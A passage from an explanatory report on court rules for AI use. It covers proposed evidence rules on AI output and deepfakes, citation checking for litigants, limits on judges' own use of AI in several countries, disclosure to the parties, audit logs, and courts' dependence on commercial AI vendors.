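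Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same reliability tests to the printout. It would have covered only AI output that amounts to an expert opinion, as Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) explains. It would not have affected lawyers' briefs or a witness who used a chatbot to polish her statement.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) approved the draft rule for public comment in 2025, scheduled two hearings for January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Its options at the 7 May meeting included revising the rule, perhaps with another round of comments, or studying it further. It decided not to advance the proposal, and Bloomberg Law reports that no version can now take effect for more than three years.

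Doubt about how often the problem arises may have counted against the rule. Bloomberg Law suggests that waiting could show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The committee has been just as cautious about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). After working on the issue at six meetings, it had a draft but had not approved it. The draft would require a party who calls a recording fake to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. The committee also had the results of a survey asking federal judges whether they were encountering deepfakes.

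In the meantime, judges can use existing rules to demand evidence that a process produces accurate results and to exclude evidence that would mislead a jury. But they have to work out case by case how those rules apply to a language model, and two judges may reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

### What litigants without lawyers can manage

Most of these rules apply equally to people who represent themselves. Keers, a barrister, welcomes Northern Ireland's practice direction, partly because it neither bans AI nor makes people ask for permission. But he worries that litigants in person have the same duties as everyone else without necessarily having the means to meet them. A litigant who is not allowed to check her citations with another AI system can look for the cases in a free public database, but she also has to understand what the judges decided.

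Plain instructions would help. The Courts Service of Ireland tells people to get a copy of every source, check that it is real, and check that their document matches what it says. The last check would have exposed the mistakes in *Farris*, which Florida's wording may not cover. The Courts Service also warns that an AI tool may confirm something is true when it isn't, and tells anyone who finds an error to correct it immediately and explain it to the court and the other party.

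The English working group's remit did not include litigants in person, but its interim report said that rules discouraging AI would take away help that many people cannot get elsewhere. It added that a declaration might at least alert the judge, though litigants could ignore it. Birss, named as the next Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, told a conference in September 2026 that these litigants now often explain their cases more clearly, according to *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026). But one had recently filed a 300-page written argument.

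He proposes a limit of perhaps five pages for explaining the case, with as many exhibits as the litigant wants. England's top courts already have page limits, but many lower courts have none. Unlike disclosure, a limit doesn't require the court to know whether anyone used AI, and it gives the opponent's lawyers less to read, which reduces their client's costs. It might also encourage litigants to put the facts first and drop unnecessary citations.

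A short document can still cite a case that does not exist, and litigants could move much of the bulk into exhibits. Someone with a complicated dispute may also struggle to choose what matters most, so a judge would need to be willing to grant extra pages.

### Testing the rules and checking citations at filing

Court rulings are a poor way to measure whether certificates or disclosure notices work. They include only the errors that someone noticed, and a notice on the first page should make judges check the citations more carefully. A disclosure rule could therefore reduce fabricated citations while increasing the number of rulings about them.

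Florida has too few rulings to test the effect of AI orders, even though some of its circuits had them before June 2026 and others did not. The state has about 7 percent of the American population, which suggests roughly 100 of the 1,492 American rulings that Vaquill counted by October 2026. That is about five for each of its twenty circuits in more than three years, even before excluding federal cases. A better study would take random samples of filings from before and after the rule and look up every citation. It should also examine what happens to litigants, because a rule could easily seem successful if people without lawyers had stopped filing. A review that Jones describes found that the justice system measures AI by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people with legal problems.

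Courts could also run this kind of check on every document as it arrives. An online filing system could use a service like Free Law Project's to look up each citation and show the filer any it cannot match. This would work even if the filer is dishonest or does not know that chatbots invent cases. It should catch invented cases, which are the most common error, but not misdescribed precedents. It would catch false quotations only if it also compared them with the text of the opinions.

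The system should warn filers rather than reject their documents, because no database is complete. Suppose filers submit 10,000 citations, 10 of them invented, and the database lacks 1 percent of real cases. The software would flag all 10 invented cases along with about 100 real ones, so only one warning in eleven would be right. A lawyer could clear a false warning by attaching a copy of the opinion. A litigant whose chatbot invented a case would find no opinion to attach and could still remove the citation.

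## What limits do courts put on judges' own use?

Courts have also written rules for judges and their staff, though many are only advisory. Under nearly all of them, a judge may not hand a decision to AI and remains responsible for every ruling. They differ on which tasks come too close to deciding, and few give anyone outside chambers a way to check what a judge did.

### England and Wales: summaries but not research

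In its October 2025 guidance, the UK Judiciary says AI may be useful for summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling emails. It advises judges to use AI for legal research only to be reminded of material they would recognise as correct, partly because chatbots often draw on American and historic law. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning." That reason is weaker now that GPT-5 has outscored the judges in the mock car accident case. A reason that will hold even if chatbots improve is that the parties are entitled to the judge's own analysis.

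Judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as public. They should use work devices and report any leak of private information. They should also discuss AI with their clerks, who need a manager's approval to use it on a courts service laptop.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose and test the tools. AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

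Turning off web access helps protect confidential documents, but it also stops the tool from looking up precedents. If a judge asks for one, the model answers from patterns it learned in training, as ChatGPT did for the lawyers in *Mata*. The restriction therefore makes the advice against using the tool for legal research more important.

The harder boundary to draw is between summarising evidence and assessing it. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judiciary has run pilots of several uses, including building chronologies and analysing documents. A model that prepares a chronology of a child protection case from a thousand pages of social workers' notes has to choose which events to include, so a judge who works from the list has let the model make a first assessment of the evidence. The UK Judiciary says that judges must always read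 the underlying documents. This is a good safeguard, but it removes much of the time saving that makes a chronology attractive.

### American courts: mostly advice

A task force of judges and court staff wrote the interim guidance that the federal judiciary circulated on 31 July 2025. In its letter to Senator Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts calls the contents "suggestions". The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution when using AI to help with novel legal questions. It says users should independently verify everything a tool produces. It also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools, so federal judges in different districts may work under quite different rules. The Administrative Office says it wants to allow experimentation until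 permanent policies are ready.

New York's state courts went further in October 2025, when they adopted an interim policy that requires judges and staff to take AI training and restricts them to approved platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Chat, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). More than 200 judges and employees had completed a Copilot pilot by January 2026. A separate document covers ethics, and the committee also wants strict limits on AI that helps with bail and sentencing. The Pakistani trial offers some support for the training requirement, since judges who took classes on their chatbot relied on it less for open legal questions.

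Texas Bar Practice publishes voluntary guidelines for judges. They warn of automation bias and of confirmation bias, which means accepting an answer because it fits what the judge already believes. Some early adopters only ask a model questions they already know the general answer to. That protects them against invented law, but it makes confirmation bias more likely, since they may stop checking once the answer sounds right.

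Other states are still working out how to supervise AI. On 24 November, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to recommend training, oversight and governance. One member is Nichole Patton, the Cook County judge who did not know which of her colleagues use AI.

### Australia: research but not summaries

In March 2026 the Council of Chief Justices of Australia and New Zealand published a new edition of its *Guide to Judicial Conduct*. Under the guide, judges "must not use Generative AI for judicial decision-making", but the ban does not cover "supportive uses". Kyrou (2026), the judge who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, pointed out in a speech that the guide does not define those uses.

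The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommends the same ban with the same exception. Everyone the Commission consulted supported a ban on AI decisions, but they disagreed about how far it should extend. The state's privacy regulator wanted it to cover any AI-supplied material that a judge uses to reach a decision, which would rule out summaries and perhaps research. Victoria's Supreme Court had no plans for guidelines and preferred to handle problems case by case.

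Some Australian rules are much stricter than the national guide. Since November 2024, judges in New South Wales have not been allowed to use generative AI to analyse evidence, formulate their reasons, or edit or proofread a judgment. Sir Colin Birss's practice of asking Copilot to find inconsistencies in a finished judgment would break that rule. One argument for banning even proofreading is Kyrou's warning that an edit for clarity can change the legal meaning. For example, a tool might replace "material risk" with "significant risk", which could state a different legal test.

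Under the code for non-judicial members of Kyrou's tribunal, members may not ask AI about the outcome of a case, have it write any part of their reasons, or get its feedback on reasons they have already written. They also may not enter any case information into a generative AI tool, but they may use one for general research if they verify the results.

This is nearly the opposite of the English position, which accepts summaries and discourages research. The tribunal's approach is better suited to appeals, which correct errors of law more readily than errors of fact. England's secure tool addresses the confidentiality objection but does not make the summaries more accurate.

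| | England and Wales | US federal courts | New York | Australia's review tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | AI may not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning | Advice not to delegate decisions | Ethics document stresses judicial independence | Members may not ask AI about the outcome |
| Research | Not recommended, except as a reminder | Extreme caution on novel questions | On approved platforms | Allowed if the member verifies it |
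| Drafting | Judge must review, verify and approve all output | Advice to verify all output | On approved platforms | Banned, including feedback on a draft |
| Confidential data | None in public chatbots | Advice on confidentiality and security | Ethics document stresses confidentiality | No case data in any generative AI tool |
| Disclosure to parties | Generally not required | Judges should consider it | None announced | No rule |
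| Approved tools | Approved tools only, without web access | Left to each court | Approved platforms only | No list, but general research only |
| Enforcement | Steering group assesses new tools and uses | None, as the guidance is advisory | Mandatory training | Part of the members' code of conduct |

These rules cover staff less thoroughly, even though a clerk and an intern caused the errors in the Wingate and Neals rulings. New South Wales directs judges to require their researchers to disclose AI use. The national guide only recommends that judges encourage staff to discuss it, which is a weak safeguard if a clerk doesn't want to. Staff may also use AI without knowing it, and even Kyrou, who avoids it, says only that he does not "knowingly" use it.

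### International rules

UNESCO's May 2025 draft guidelines for courts, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission describes them, tell judges to verify what AI produces and to keep personal data out of external tools. They also say that a judge who uses AI to draft a ruling should disclose this, put the chatbot's text in quotation marks and cite it, and that the parties should be able to contest decisions that AI supported. Marking the text would have helped readers of the Mississippi order, but it's unclear whether quotation marks belong around a sentence that a model drafted and a judge then revised three times.

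The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a dispute. Research tools can therefore be high-risk even if a judge makes every decision. The category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight, which includes making users aware of automation bias. These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them until December 2027.

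### Should judges tell the parties?

Jurisdictions disagree most about disclosure. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, Colombia requires judges and court staff to state whether, how and with which tools they used AI in a decision, and the Vatican requires them to identify AI-generated content. Canada's Federal Court has promised to consult the public before it uses AI to make judgments. California tells judges to consider disclosure when AI creates content for the public, while New Zealand tells them disclosure is unnecessary.

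The main argument for disclosure is that people can respond only to what they know about. If a model's summary leaves out a witness, the party who called that witness is most likely to notice. Texas Bar Practice warns judges that local rules may require disclosure because judges have a duty not to receive information privately. There is also a question of fairness, because the UK Judiciary tells judges to ask litigants who seem to have used a chatbot what checks they made, but litigants have no matching right to ask the judge.

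The main argument against disclosure is that a judge's prompts deserve the same privacy as her conversations with clerks. The Victorian Law Reform Commission heard that judges in Victoria worry about their reputations if their searches and prompts become known. Courts also don't disclose which clerk wrote a first draft. Canadian guidance treats clerks and computer programs alike, in that judges may not delegate decisions to either.

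Disclosure could also have perverse effects. Losing parties might appeal because of a notice about a harmless use, such as checking grammar. Judges who use AI carefully and disclose it would attract criticism that judges who don't disclose their use would avoid. Notices would become less informative as AI use spreads, just as they would on lawyers' briefs.

The comparison with clerks is fair for general legal research, where a clerk or a model leads the judge to public sources. It is weaker when the model summarises the evidence. A judge can ask a clerk what she left out and why, and the clerk will probably remember. A model can answer too, but its answer may not reflect how it wrote the summary. The parties also know that clerks read their files, but may not know that a commercial model has processed them.

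Disclosure should therefore depend on the task. A judge should tell the parties if AI summarised their evidence or assessed their arguments, ideally before the ruling, so they can point out mistakes. Proofreading and general background research don't need a notice. Christopher McNall's notice in *VP Evans v HMRC* came only with the ruling, so the parties couldn't correct his AI summaries beforehand.

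Disclosure can be easy when nobody objects. In *Re B* (2026), an English family court case, both parents had learning and cognitive difficulties, so Judge Hesford used the judiciary's secure version of Copilot to turn her full judgment into a simplified summary and a bullet-point version, the Law Gazette reports. All the parties and their lawyers agreed. The main judgment opens with a note naming the tool and explaining what it was asked to do, according to the Transparency Project, a British charity that explains family court cases. Judges wrote plain-language judgments before AI, including one in 2016 for a mother and her children. *Re B* is only weak evidence about harder cases, because the judge had already decided and the parties could compare the short versions with the full one.

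### Can anyone check that the judge decided?

Every set of rules relies on the judge staying responsible, which can mean that the judge answers for mistakes or that the judge actually made the decision. Signing a ruling makes the judge answerable for mistakes but doesn't show who made the decision. The Fifth Circuit held Wingate responsible for an order based on a chatbot's summary, but it still had no record of when he had made up his mind.

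The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites two Australian rulings on why the judge's own attention matters. In *DPP v Harika*, Justice Gillard held, much as Massachusetts's highest court had in *Cormier v. Carty*, that the duty to give reasons "focuses the mind on the issues." In *Cesan*, where a judge had fallen asleep during a trial, Chief Justice French wrote that if a court appears not to attend to the evidence, a fair observer would ordinarily take this as a sign that it is not following the judicial process. A judge who reads only a model's summary may be as inattentive to the evidence as one who is asleep, but nobody in the courtroom can see it.

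A judge's own part in deciding a case can matter even if the ruling is good. Stephen Gageler, Australia's chief justice, expects a model trained on the law reports to produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. He thinks that within two years its predictions could come close to an individual judge's or surpass them. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor, answers that judges exercise judgment, which is different from predicting a result or imitating a judgment's text. The judge's role also matters in practice because appeal courts defer to findings of fact on the assumption that a judge weighed the evidence.

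A log of prompts and answers, kept with a dated note of the decision, would be better evidence than a signature. But following privacy advice can destroy this evidence. The UK Judiciary tells judges to turn off chat history in public chatbots where they can, which means the conversations are deleted after 30 days. Texas Bar Practice suggests considering whether to keep or delete the history after each session. A court's own secure system could avoid the conflict by keeping the log sealed unless an appeal court asked for it. Sealing the log would also address most of the judges' worry about their reputations.

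Few courts require such records. Brazil's national rule, Resolution 615 of 2025, lets judges choose whether to disclose in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but requires the court's system to record the use automatically for monitoring and possible audit. The EU's logging duty would produce similar records for high-risk systems. In Pennsylvania, tracking AI use in chambers is only a recommended best practice. England requires a judge to review, verify and approve every output, but the judge's signature doesn't show whether they skimmed a summary or checked it line by line.

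Review steps are easier to check if they produce documents, such as Wingate's printouts of cited cases. For evidence, staff could similarly attach the page of the record that supports each finding, much as the Los Angeles tool links each answer to a quotation. Such rules matter because the trial of that tool showed that having a person in charge does not guarantee accuracy.

Audits can find mistakes even when no one knows whether the judge used AI. The Los Angeles researchers found dozens of defective judgments by rechecking a sample of files. Courts could do the same with ordinary rulings by looking up every citation and comparing a few findings with the evidence. Reviewers would need access to sealed material, and the judges under review should not choose the sample.

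Public evaluations of the tools are also rare. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* reports that Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University identified 45 AI tools in use or development across civil and family justice and advice services in Britain, only seven of which had any publicly available evaluation. The English judiciary's pilots tested how reliable their tools were and how much human checking they needed. Publishing the error rates for each task would help judges decide when to check a summary more closely.

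### Who controls the tools?

Even a careful judge depends on software that the court does not control. Hilborne describes a November 2026 report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory by Natalie Byrom, the former courts service adviser. Byrom argues that the government and the courts service in England and Wales are handing digital services to private companies through "delegation by default". The courts service used to favour technology that the public sector built and owned. She attributes the change to tight budgets, the underperformance of a £1 billion digital reform programme and the rapid arrival of generative AI, and concludes that regulation has not kept pace.

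Her most striking example is Copilot. Family judges have been using the secure version even though Microsoft said that people should not use it "in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights". Almost every family ruling affects someone's legal rights. A judge could reasonably reply that only the ruling has legal effect, not the summary, but this depends on the same unclear boundary between supporting a decision and making one. The warning could matter in the EU too, because the high-risk category depends on what a system is intended for. A general chatbot sold with such a warning might fall outside that category even if judges use it on their cases.

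The government points to a data protection assessment as another safeguard. A justice minister told Parliament in November 2025 that officials had carried one out before giving judges Copilot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). Such an assessment covers how the software handles personal information, not whether it summarises a witness statement accurately.

Testing is harder when the supplier keeps changing the product. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) points out that outsiders can't inspect the training data or internal workings of proprietary models such as Copilot, so they can judge these models only by their behaviour. New versions and new system instructions can change that behaviour, so a test passed in January may reveal little about the tool judges use in June. The insurance experiment on ordinary meaning showed how much a developer's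 tuning can change a model's answers.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission has a broader concern about judicial independence, because developers make technical choices that could bias a tool, and commercial secrecy may prevent a judge from examining those choices. Justice Perry of Australia's Federal Court has also warned that foreign states could interfere with or monitor courts through privately developed tools. England's requirement to keep data in the UK reduces the risk of surveillance but does not affect who trains the model.

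Courts have long depended on private publishers, and judges rarely worry that Westlaw threatens their independence. That experience is only partly reassuring about chatbots, because a chatbot's summary of a precedent may be different each time and there is no official version to compare it with. A publisher's copy is the same for everyone, and a judge can check it against the court's original.

Building a national model from scratch would probably cost far more than most court systems can afford. A cheaper option is to run an existing model on the court's own computers and keep the same version until a new one passes the same tests. New Jersey already runs a commercial model inside its own network. This protects the documents, but a court would need a contract or its own copy of the model to decide when to change versions. A fixed model would miss later improvements, but the court could still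 update its library of precedents and might not have to give up much quality. The Nuffield Foundation reports that smaller models and models built for law can outperform general ones on some British legal tasks, although the government's purchasing does not yet reflect this.

Until they have that kind of control, courts could at least use their contracts to require suppliers to give notice of every update, allow a retest before judges receive it, and let the court keep its own logs. Illinois's new committee could consider such terms, but two of its members work for companies that sell technology to lawyers. Their expertise is useful, and the committee should make sure that they don't help choose their employers' products.
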